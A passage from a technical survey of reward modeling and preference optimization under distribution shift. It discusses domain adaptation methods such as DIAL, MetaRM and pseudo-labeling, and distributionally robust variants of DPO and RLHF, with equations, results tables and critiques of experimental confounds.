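4. The reward head and the language model learn to predict the source judgments, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

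The difference between the critic's average outputs estimates the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least average distance one would have to move the source embeddings to turn them into the target embeddings. Unlike the KL divergence, it remains informative when the two sets don't overlap at all. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\;\; L_{\text{src}}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)] - \lambda_{\text{gp}}\,G(\psi)\Big)$$

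where $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the language model, the reward head and the critic. $L_{\text{src}}$ is the loss on the source comparisons, $d$ is the critic's output, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of alignment. The term $G$ penalizes a critic whose output changes too steeply, because scaling up the outputs would otherwise make the difference arbitrarily large.

### One true reward for both domains

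Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound on the reward model's error in the target:

$$\epsilon_T(r) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(r) + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T), \qquad \epsilon_D(r) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)\big)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon_D(r)$ is the average probability, under the scores, that the wrong response wins in domain $D$. $K$ is the maximum rate at which the score can change as the text changes, and $W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target distributions of prompt–response pairs. If the two domains are close and the scores change slowly, the error can't be much larger in the target than in the source. The factor of ½ arises because the error depends on two scores, each of which can change at a rate of up to $K$, and the slope of $\sigma$ is at most ¼.

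The bound assumes that a single true reward $f$ gives $y_w$ a higher value than $y_l$ in both domains, so it guarantees nothing under judgment shift. Suppose the prompts and responses are identical in both domains, but the target's judges have the opposite preference on every pair. The distance is then zero, so the bound implies that the target error is no higher than the source error. But $y_w$ and $y_l$ have swapped places, and since $\sigma(-m) = 1-\sigma(m)$, the target error is $1-\epsilon_S$. A reward model with a 5% error in the source would have a 95% error in the target.

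Another limitation is that the theorem uses the distance between two sets of texts, which training can't change, while DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings. The bound would apply to the embeddings only if the true reward depended on the embedding in the same way in both domains, which unlabeled data can't ensure.

Comparison data provide a simple illustration, because exactly half of the responses are preferred. Suppose the language model places the source's preferred responses at +1 on a line and the rejected ones at −1. The source and target embeddings match perfectly if it places the target's good responses at +1 and its bad ones at −1, or the reverse. The critic cannot distinguish source from target in either case, but the reward model ranks every target pair correctly in the first and incorrectly in the second.

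Wu and Choudhury describe a failure of this kind in a task where the model picks the odd one out from a list of foods. Each source list contains four fruits and one vegetable, and each target list contains four vegetables and one fruit. A reward model can get every source list right with the rule "pick whatever isn't a fruit", which is wrong on every target list. DIAL could bring the fruit and vegetable embeddings together and still learn this rule, because the critic gets no information about which answers are correct. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data, so that the only rule that fits is to pick the item that doesn't belong to the group.

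The odd-one-out experiment was less extreme, because the odd item could come from any of four other food categories. Across 20 combinations of source and target, DIAL picked the right item 56% of the time, compared with 32% for a reward model trained only on the source and 20% for guessing. The source-only model did worst when it was trained on lists of fruits and tested on lists of snacks, where it was right only 9% of the time. DIAL raised this to 46%. So alignment often leads to a better rule, though it isn't guaranteed to.

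### Four transfers

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four changes of domain, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

- **Language:** The source was English comparisons from three of SHP's Reddit forums. The target was machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese.
- **Clean to noisy text:** A language model rewrote Reddit posts in formal English for the source, and the target was posts as people had written them.
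- **Ten labels to a full dataset:** The source was ten comparisons from CValues, a safety dataset, and the target was the rest of it, with 130,000 unlabeled examples for training.
- **Short arguments to long essays:** The source was fragments of student essays, of about 10 to 100 words, with human scores. The target was whole essays of about 200 to 600 words.

The table shows accuracy for the first three and the correlation with human scores for the essays. Two baselines add ordinary text prediction to source training, one on the source's preferred responses and the other on the target's text. The last two columns show oracles, which are reward models that had access to target labels that DIAL does not use.

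| Transfer | Source only | Plus source text | Plus target text | DIAL | Target labels | Both sets of labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 62% | 61% | 62% | 66% | 66% | 68% |
| Clean to noisy | 67% | 65% | 65% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Ten labels to full dataset | 85% | 75% | 73% | 92% | 100% | – |
| Arguments to essays | 0.516 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 0.860 |

Across languages, DIAL did as well on average as training on target labels. It improved on the source-only model most where that model had room to improve. On legal questions in Korean, DIAL raised accuracy from 60% to 68%. On simple explanations in Chinese, the source-only model already matched the model trained on target labels, and DIAL did not improve accuracy.

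The first three transfers suit the method unusually well because the standard for judging responses stays the same. The translated and rewritten posts kept their original Reddit votes, and the ten safety examples came from the target dataset. Wu and Choudhury translated whole datasets, so the unlabeled Korean posts were apparently the English source posts in another language. A developer with a new task would rarely have source and target data that match this closely.

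The essay test is closer to that situation, and DIAL helped much less there. It closed only 18% of the gap between source-only training and training on target labels. Its lead of 0.010 over the other two baselines is no larger than the variation between runs, and it came slightly behind both on a second measure based only on the order of the scores. The researchers suspect that fragments and full essays are too different to align. The graders may also have judged single arguments and complete essays by different criteria, which would be a judgment shift.

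DIAL is also harder to train than an ordinary reward model. The critic and the language model have opposing objectives, which can make training unstable, and Wu and Choudhury had to adjust learning rates and other settings in some experiments. They also found that, when they fixed the total number of examples for Korean legal questions, accuracy peaked with about 40% unlabeled target data and 60% labeled source data.

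A developer with labeled preference data from several sources can try to learn what transfers between them. In *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, Jia (2024) trains one reward model so that when it is used to fine-tune a policy on each source, the policy ranks that source's comparisons correctly. The reward model then guides fine-tuning on example responses from the target task, without any preference labels from that task.

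### Following the policy as it changes

When training the policy causes the shift, the policy's own responses provide the unlabelled target data. Wu and Choudhury tried DIAL in this setting with 227 prompts that test whether a model can tell harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a Python process. After each pass of PPO, they treated the policy's latest responses as the target and adapted the reward model to them. The policy improved faster than under ordinary PPO and did better on a held-out set.

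Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, start from a different symptom. They noticed that as PPO continues, the reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt, which leaves the policy with little to learn from. Their method pushes the scores apart again. For $k$ responses $s_1,\dots,s_k$ that the current policy wrote to a prompt $x$, they measure separation by

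$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big)$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the reward model's parameters. Each update then has two steps:

1. Take a trial step that increases the separation: $\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$.
2. Calculate the gradient of the ordinary loss $L$ on the original comparisons at $\theta'$, and use it to update the original parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta')$.

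The trial step itself is temporary. Its purpose is to change which lessons the reward model takes from the old comparisons. For a small step,

$$L(\theta') \approx L(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\cdot\nabla J(\theta)$$

and the last term is negative when fitting the comparisons better would also separate the policy's responses. Training therefore favors patterns in the old data that are useful for telling the new responses apart.

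$J$ depends only on the size of each difference, so ranking two responses in the wrong order raises it as much as ranking them correctly. MetaRM relies on the original comparisons for the right order, but they may not be a good guide for responses very unlike the ones they cover. Similar scores can also be correct, because a policy's responses to a prompt may become more alike in quality as the policy improves.

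Dou and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and alternated between adapting the reward model and running PPO. After each round, GPT-4 compared the policy's responses to 100 prompts with those of the model before PPO. The table shows how often the policy won. The other comparisons were ties or losses.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
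| Helpfulness | 39% | 62% | 73% | 67% | – |
| Harmlessness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 64% | – |
| Summaries | 51% | 55% | 67% | 78% | 72% |

With 100 prompts, any one of the final drops could be due to chance, but human judges saw a decline in the same rounds on all three tasks. In the dialogue experiment, the reward was still rising in the fourth round, so MetaRM seems to delay overoptimization without preventing it. Dou and colleagues had no automatic way to tell when to stop.

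GPT-4 preferred helpfulness responses from MetaRM's best round 65% of the time and those from ordinary PPO 5% of the time. For summaries, it preferred MetaRM's best round 62% of the time and PPO 31%. These comparisons favour MetaRM because the researchers picked the best round after seeing the results, and because MetaRM's policies had three or four rounds of reinforcement learning, while ordinary PPO apparently had one. Repeating PPO for as many rounds without the separation step would show how much that step contributes.

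*Reward learning on policy* goes further than MetaRM by deciding which of the new responses is better. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, assume that when a policy answers a prompt many times, the most common answer is usually the best:

1. Train a reward model and a policy in the usual way, then have the policy write ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts.
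2. Group the responses that have the same meaning, and drop the prompt if the largest group contains fewer than half of them.
3. Take the response with the highest reward in the largest group as the preferred one, and a random response from outside it as the rejected one.
4. Retrain the reward model on these pairs together with the original comparisons, then train a new policy against it.

With LLaMA-7B and automated judges, this raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2% on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaFarm benchmark. With human comparisons and human judges, the win rate rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. Gains on two smaller benchmarks were similar, but one has only 80 prompts, so its 5-point gain amounts to four prompts.

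The new labels were not very accurate. They agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated judges on 59% of pairs, compared with 56% when the original reward model ranked two responses and 52% when the policy chose between them. Keeping prompts without a dominant answer lowered agreement to 55%. But dropping these prompts mostly removes open-ended requests, which have many acceptable answers and are where preference data matter most. For example, the method kept a request to explain why the sky is blue but dropped a question about what to add to a fruit salad.

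Lang and colleagues also tested a version without new labels. It treats two of the policy's responses to the same prompt as views of the same thing and trains the reward model to represent them similarly. MetaRM does nearly the opposite, trying to separate such responses. Yet this version also beat PPO, with a win rate of 49.1%. The explanations for the two methods are hard to reconcile. Some of each method's improvement may come from retraining itself, although retraining the reward model isn't always enough. With a related objective in place of the original, the win rate was 44.4%, below that of PPO.

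### Pretraining on unlabeled responses

Unlabeled data can also make a small number of target labels go further. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, train a generative reward model, which reads a prompt and two responses and outputs "A" or "B". Before it sees any preferences, they train it to write both responses, one after the other, from the prompt alone. The loss for this stage is

$$L_{\text{pre}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

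Adapting the model with unlabelled data from the target task teaches it what responses to that task's prompts look like and how two of them can differ. The model then needs labels only to learn which differences matter to the judges.

Wang and colleagues tested the value of in-domain text by pretraining on 100,000 unlabeled pairs of responses and then fine-tuning on 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries.

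| Unlabeled data for pretraining | Accuracy on summaries |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.5% |
| General responses, without any summaries | 67.4% |
| General responses, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Pretraining on summaries improved accuracy by 18.2 points. Pretraining on data with no summaries improved it by 10.9 points, so most of the benefit came from training on pairs of responses in general, and the remaining 7.3 points came from matching the target task. For comparison, a reward model trained on all 92,000 labeled summary comparisons reached 77.8% accuracy.

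GRAM's final labels come from the target's own judges, so it doesn't need DIAL's assumption of a shared true reward, but someone has to collect those labels. The experiment also doesn't show whether pretraining on target text would help a reward model whose labels all come from another domain.

### Pseudo-labels from a stronger model

A developer without target labels can ask a more capable model for them. A judgment that a model assigns to target data that no person has judged is called a *pseudo-label*. Karouzos and colleagues compared this with other ways of adapting, using pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B models that had no instruction training. They studied three changes of domain:

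- **Summaries:** from Reddit posts, with OpenAI's human comparisons, to CNN and Daily Mail articles.
- **Advice:** from Reddit's AskEngineers forum to AskCulinary.
- **Safety:** from PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts about cybercrime to its prompts about violence and physical harm.

For each one, they tried supervised fine-tuning alone and with five preference methods: DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO. KTO learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model. GRPO resembles PPO but scores each response relative to the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

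Karouzos and colleagues adapted the models in several ways. The simplest used source data for both fine-tuning and preference training. Others used target examples for fine-tuning, alone or mixed with source examples, but still took the preferences from the source. The pseudo-labeled version used synthetic target data for both stages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the teacher, wrote three responses to each target prompt. The researchers labeled each one as better than the response already in the dataset, without having anyone compare the two.

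GPT-5-nano then judged whether each model's summary of a news article was better than the dataset's own summary. These are the win rates for Llama, which won 16.0% of the time before any training:

| Method | Source data only | Fine-tuning on both domains, source preferences | Fine-tuning on target, source preferences | Pseudo-labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.1% | 57.3% | 54.9% | 83.4% |
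| DPO | 58.1% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 51.1% | 55.4% | 56.4% | 83.0% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 60.7% | 63.1% | 80.2% |

Pseudo-labels gave by far the highest win rates, and the choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. The highest win rate, 83.37%, came from supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries, without any preference training. ORPO reached 82.4% with pseudo-labels. The smaller OLMo model gained less, but the version trained with DPO on pseudo-labels won 72.3% of the time, more than any OLMo model trained without them.

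Karouzos and colleagues also emphasize the gap between source and target performance. With source data only, DPO won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 58.1% on news, a gap of 31.8 points. GRPO's gap was only 3.8 points because it did worse on Reddit posts, winning 62.6%, and practically the same on news. They conclude from the smaller gap that GRPO avoids specializing too much in the source, but a developer who cares only about the target would have little reason to choose between the two methods on this evidence.

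The order of training also mattered. Fine-tuning on news and then on Reddit posts gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, while the reverse order gave 35.2%, even though it ended with news, the target task. Adding a round of Reddit fine-tuning between news fine-tuning and DPO raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.6%.

On cooking questions, the change of forum made little difference to scores. Pseudo-labels raised Llama's win rate to between 72% and 76%, compared with about 60% for most other versions. The change of forum had little effect partly because the judge accepted cooking advice written in the style of an engineer. When the researchers told the judge to expect the tone of a culinary professional, source-only models lost 3 to 4 points and the pseudo-labelled DPO model gained 3.5.

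Safety scores are the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool classified as not harmful. With pseudo-labels, every Llama version except the one trained with PPO scored above 95% on prompts about violence, while GRPO with a source-trained reward model scored 39.5%. The one clear failure was OLMo, which scored 95.6% after fine-tuning on the teacher's responses but only 63.1% after DPO on the pseudo-labels. Without pseudo-labels, the best OLMo version used KTO directly on the pretrained model and scored 76.5%.

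### The same opponent in training and testing

The summarization result has a confound. Training and testing use different articles, but both involve comparisons with the dataset's summaries. Every pseudo-label ranks the teacher's summary above the dataset's, and the test measures whether the trained model's summary is better than the dataset's.

Karouzos and colleagues checked 200 of the pseudo-labels with GPT-5-nano, which was also the judge in the test, and it preferred the teacher's news summary 96.5% of the time. A model that imitated the teacher perfectly would therefore win about 96.5% of its test comparisons, even if newspaper readers liked the originals better, because neither the training data nor the test uses readers' judgments.

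Fine-tuning on the target has a much lower ceiling because it trains the model to imitate the same summaries it is judged against. A perfect imitation should win half the time, and Llama won 54.9%. The 28-point difference between this and the pseudo-labeled result may reflect how much GPT-5-nano prefers the teacher's writing to the dataset's, more than how well each approach adapts a model to news. The dataset's summaries are easy to beat when the judge values fluent prose, since they began as bullet points.

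Supervised fine-tuning did at least as well as the preference methods, even though it learned only from the teacher's summaries and never saw the dataset's summaries as rejected responses. This shows that copying the teacher was enough. Using only a tenth of the synthetic data changed the win rates by less than 1.5 points, which also suggests that the models were learning a way of writing that takes few examples to learn. The experiment is therefore better evidence for distillation, in which a small model imitates a larger one, than for learning from synthetic preferences.

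Karouzos and colleagues considered a related objection, that the teacher's summaries are simply better and would help in any domain. They had the same teacher summarize Reddit posts and trained Llama on those summaries instead.

| Training data | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Reddit data | 36.1% | 58.1% |
| Reddit posts with pseudo-labels | 44.2% | 62.9% |
| News articles with pseudo-labels | 83.4% | 78.5% |

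Training on the teacher's Reddit summaries improved news summarization a little, and training on its news summaries improved it far more. For supervised fine-tuning, this is good evidence that the examples need to come from the target task. The evidence is less clear for DPO, because switching from Reddit to news also turns the rejected responses into the kind of summary that the test compares the model's summaries against. The control also doesn't address the main problem, because every row uses the same comparison summaries and judge.

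Comparing the models' summaries with those of an unrelated model would weaken the confound, and having people judge them would be better still. The researchers compared GPT-5-nano with human annotators only on the advice task, where the annotators agreed with it 62% to 80% of the time. That task shares the confound because its test also compares each output with a response from the dataset, and GPT-5-nano rated the teacher's answer above the dataset's in 97.5% of the cooking pairs they checked.

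The safety scores avoid this problem because they don't depend on a reference response. However, the teacher was told to decline harmful requests, and the measure counts any harmless reply as a success, including a refusal to answer a reasonable question. The high scores show that a small model can learn from a teacher to decline requests in a new category of harm, but not whether it stayed helpful.

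### Less varied summaries

Pseudo-labels also made the models' writing more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues used the Llama models to generate 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles, then measured how much the summaries of each article differed in meaning. The measure is one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, so 0 means they all have the same meaning.

| Method | Source data only | Fine-tuning on both domains | Pseudo-labels |
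| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Variety of wording also fell, from 0.86 to 0.51 on a length-adjusted scale for supervised fine-tuning. PPO and GRPO kept more variety in meaning, possibly because they train on the policy's own responses instead of the teacher's.

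Low variety among 16 summaries of one article isn't necessarily a fault, since accurate summaries ought to agree, but repeating a template across different articles is harder to defend. The pseudo-labeled DPO model used the same template, beginning "The article discusses", for articles on food trends, a Greek island and football refereeing. About 10% of its summaries contained such stock phrases, compared with 0.2% of the dataset's own summaries. The model picked up these phrases from its teacher, which used them in 10.5% of its summaries. GPT-5-nano scored one summary at a time, and its scores did not reveal the repetition.

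## Training for the worst case over possible targets

Importance weights require a known target, and adapting with unlabeled data requires at least some of its prompts. A developer who is about to release a model to the public may have neither. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of training without them. The developer chooses a set of distributions that might include the target, usually everything within some distance of the source, and trains the model to do as well as possible on the worst of them:

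$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the source distribution of comparisons $z$, $\ell$ is the training loss, $D$ measures the distance between distributions, and $\rho$ is the radius of the set. With $\rho = 0$, this is ordinary training.

Training for the worst case can lower accuracy on the source, as it does for the reward model that uses only length. That model agreed with 74% of judgments in the source, where most prompts were open-ended, and 26% in a target where most were factual. If the set of possible targets contains every mix of the two types, the worst-case loss is lowest when the model scores all lengths equally, because favoring longer responses raises the loss on factual prompts and favoring shorter ones raises it on open-ended prompts. The model then agrees with half of all judgments under any mix, which is 24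 points worse on the source and 24 points better on that target. The reward model that also uses the prompt type loses no accuracy, because its best setting for each type is the same under every mix.

### How the worst case becomes a set of weights

Searching over every distribution in the set looks impossible, but for a set defined by KL divergence the answer has a simple form. Maximizing the average loss with a charge of $\tau$ per unit of divergence gives

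$$Q(z) \;\propto\; P(z)\,e^{\ell(z;\theta)/\tau}$$

so the worst distribution gives exponentially more weight to comparisons with a high loss. Substituting this back removes the inner maximization:

$$\max_{Q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\rho + \tau\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big\}$$

The right-hand side is called the *dual*, and it needs only source data. A small $\tau$ corresponds to a large radius.

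Four equally common comparisons might have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0. The loss of 2.0 means the model gave the judge's choice a probability of only 14%.

| $\tau$ | Radius $\rho$ | Weights, in order of loss | Worst-case average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 22%, 23%, 24%, 31% | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 10%, 12%, 17%, 61% | 1.41 |
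| 0.5 | 0.88 | 2%, 4%, 7%, 88% | 1.82 |

If the fourth comparison is about cars and the others are about cooking, the extra weight prepares the model for a target with more questions about cars. But the extra weight trains the model on a mistake if the fourth comparison is mislabeled.

### KL DPO and Wasserstein DPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO to train for the worst case over a set of possible targets, and defines that set in two ways. Both sets are defined over whole comparisons (prompt, responses and judgment), so in principle they include shifts in all three.

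KL DPO uses the exponential weights. The researchers set $\tau$ by hand instead of solving for it, and calculate the weights within each training batch.

Wasserstein DPO uses the Wasserstein distance, so its set contains any distribution that one could reach by moving the source comparisons a short distance on average. Unlike the KL set, it can include comparisons that nobody collected. Searching over all nearby texts isn't practical, but for a small radius the worst-case loss is close to

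$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\big\|^2}$$

The added term is large when a slight change to a comparison would change its loss a lot. Since one can't change a word slightly, Xu and colleagues calculate the gradient with respect to the words' embeddings. They also drop the square root, which makes the penalty easier to calculate on small batches. In this form, the method mainly protects against changes in wording. Reversing a judgment swaps the two responses, which usually changes the embeddings a lot, so the penalty probably covers judgment shift less well than the theory does.

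The researchers nevertheless mainly tested judgment shift. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences for text that expressed mostly fear, then scored it by preferences that moved gradually toward anger. DPO's score fell as the preferences moved, while both robust versions stayed roughly level and beat DPO under the shift. In another, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on judgments that combined two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five test qualities, three of which were not used in training.

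They also tested larger models on general abilities. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KL DPO raised accuracy on instruction following from 62% to 75% and on hard math from 3% to 22%, but lowered accuracy on multistep reasoning about stories from 44% to 36%. They report no Wasserstein results at this size because that method needs two gradient calculations per step.

The gains may be due more to a poor DPO run than to robustness. When Jian and Yang trained the same Llama model with ordinary DPO, using the same reward model as the judge, it scored 75% on instruction following and 20% on math, about the same as KL DPO. The two studies' training settings differed, but DPO's 3% in the first study suggests that it damaged the model and that KL DPO avoided the damage. KL DPO may have done this by learning from less of the data. With $\tau = 0.01$, the setting used for these figures, a comparison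 with a loss 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few comparisons could dominate each batch.

Jian and Yang also measured how much training for the worst case lowers accuracy on the source task. They built a benchmark from the same emotion data, then changed the mix of topics, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms and altered the preferences. The table gives average accuracy at ranking pairs.

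| Method | Qwen 0.5B, source | Qwen 0.5B, all shifts | Llama 1B, source | Llama 1B, all shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 86.9% | 82.6% | 88.8% | 87.4% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.9% | 84.2% | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Group-robust DPO | 84.9% | 82.1% | 89.0% | 87.5% |

With Qwen, Wasserstein DPO scored 2.0 points lower than ordinary DPO on the source and 1.6 points higher under the combined shift. With Llama, it was slightly worse than ordinary DPO in both settings. Ordinary DPO lost only 1.3 points to the shift with Llama, so a robust method had little to recover.

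According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sahu and Wells have extended the idea beyond DPO by building a similar version of REBEL, another method for training on preferences.

### Robust reward models and reinforcement learning

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) makes both stages of RLHF robust, as well as DPO, and focuses on prompt shift. It measures the distance between two distributions by *total variation*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. In the four-comparison example, a radius of 0.25 moves the weight on the comparison with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, which then has 50%. With a radius of 1, all the weight in each batch goes to the comparison with the highest loss.

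In practice, the method uses the same shortcut as KL DPO and finds the worst weights within each batch. During reinforcement learning, it gives more weight to prompts where the policy's penalized reward is lowest. The convergence proof for this stage covers natural policy gradient, but the experiments use PPO.

The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset. The table shows accuracy at ranking pairs of responses. HHH Alignment and MT-Bench are shifted targets for DPO. Scores can be compared only within a column.

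| Radius | Reward model on RewardBench | DPO on the source | DPO on HHH Alignment | DPO on MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary) | 72.3% | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 61.3% | 68.9% | 61.9% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 0.6 | 56.2% | 63.8% | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| 0.8 | 54.1% | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

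The reward model's best average was 0.6 points above ordinary training, which is about the size of the standard errors. Its accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but on difficult chat comparisons it fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. For PPO, results on the source and both targets were between 0.7 points worse and 1.7 points better than the ordinary version at every radius.

DPO improved more, but it also improved on the source, by up to 3.6 points. Training for the worst case should lower performance there, or at best leave it unchanged. Perhaps ordinary DPO was undertrained, and concentrating on difficult comparisons sped up learning. If so, some of the improvement on the other two test sets may have the same cause and not reflect robustness to shift.

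### Limiting the worst case to human-preferred text

*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses datasets that mix human-preferred responses with AI-generated ones. This mixture creates a response shift because the developer wants a model that matches the human-preferred part. Plain DRO would put weight on any high-loss comparison, including those made of odd AI-generated text that the target doesn't contain.

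Their method, DoRA, first trains small classifiers to distinguish human-preferred responses from others. If a classifier gives a response a probability $c$ of being human-preferred, the odds $c/(1-c)$ estimate how much more common it is in the target than in the other source, up to a constant. DoRA averages these ratios over a comparison's responses, with a limit on extreme values, to get a factor $h(z)$. It then trains on

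$$\min_\theta\;\tau\log\mathbb{E}_P\Big[e^{\,h(z)\,\ell(z;\theta)/\tau}\Big]$$

A comparison now gets a large weight only if both its loss and its $h$ are high. In the four-comparison example with $\tau=1$, if the last comparison has $h = 0.2$ and the others have $h = 1$, its share of the weight in each update falls from 61% to about 6%.

Zhu and colleagues added two responses from a Mistral model to each pair in HH-RLHF and a summarization dataset, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the expanded data. They tried three losses that can rank several responses at once: RRHF, LIRE and a version of DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's preferred response.

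| Loss and task | Ordinary | DRO only | Classifier weights only | DoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, dialogue | 75.0% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| RRHF, dialogue | 76.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| DPO, summaries | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| RRHF, summaries | 70.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% | 72.0% |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 81.0% |

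Plain DRO gained at most 1 point and lost between 8 and 17 points in three of the six cases. DoRA beat ordinary training in five. This is good evidence that the choice of set matters, at least when the data contain responses from very different sources.

DoRA's target is narrower than the phrase "human-preferred" suggests. The classifiers learn to recognize whatever the dataset labeled as preferred, which in HH-RLHF is mostly text that a model wrote and a crowdworker picked. If the crowdworkers share a bias, the classifiers learn it too. The method also requires rough information about where each response came from. On UltraFeedback, where the preferred responses come from many models, DoRA lowered DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 18.8% to 18.3%, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that this mixture made the responses harder to classify.

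### Protecting the worst-served group

When a developer knows which groups the judges belong to, the set can be every mix of those groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the loss for whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;D_g)$$

where $D_g$ contains group $g$'s comparisons. The researchers abbreviate group robust preference optimization as GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually known by that name.

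Training alternates between two updates. The first multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. The second updates the policy using those weights, with a correction so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage. The prompt also states the group, so the policy can answer each group differently. This reduces the conflict between groups, but the developer must know each user's group after release.

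Ramesh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a squared loss instead of DPO's. The robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap between countries. It put more weight on the two countries the model had predicted worst before preference training.

They acknowledge that this objective can be too conservative and lower average performance, and suggest a parameter to balance worst-case and average performance. They also report no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. In Jian and Yang's emotion tests, the group-robust version lowered Qwen's accuracy on the source by 2.0 points and didn't reduce Llama's. When only the mix of groups changed, accuracy for the worst group rose by 0.6 points with Qwen and was practically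 unchanged with Llama.

A high loss doesn't always mean that the model serves a group badly. If 90% of one group agree on each pair and only 60% of another do, the lowest losses a model can reach are about 0.33 and 0.67. Worst-case training therefore keeps adding weight to the second group even when the model already predicts its preferences as well as possible.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, deal with groups that nobody has identified. They start with several reward models, assign each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each reward model on its members, and repeat. PPO then trains the policy on the reward model that currently gives it the lowest average score:

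$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

where $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model. The developer still has to choose the number of groups.

They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different tastes. When one group had ten times as many people as the other, a single reward model matched 72% of the majority's judgments and 42% of the minority's. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model for three pairs of groups and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's responses with the original model's.

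| Training | Pair 1: majority, minority | Pair 2: majority, minority | Pair 3: majority, minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |
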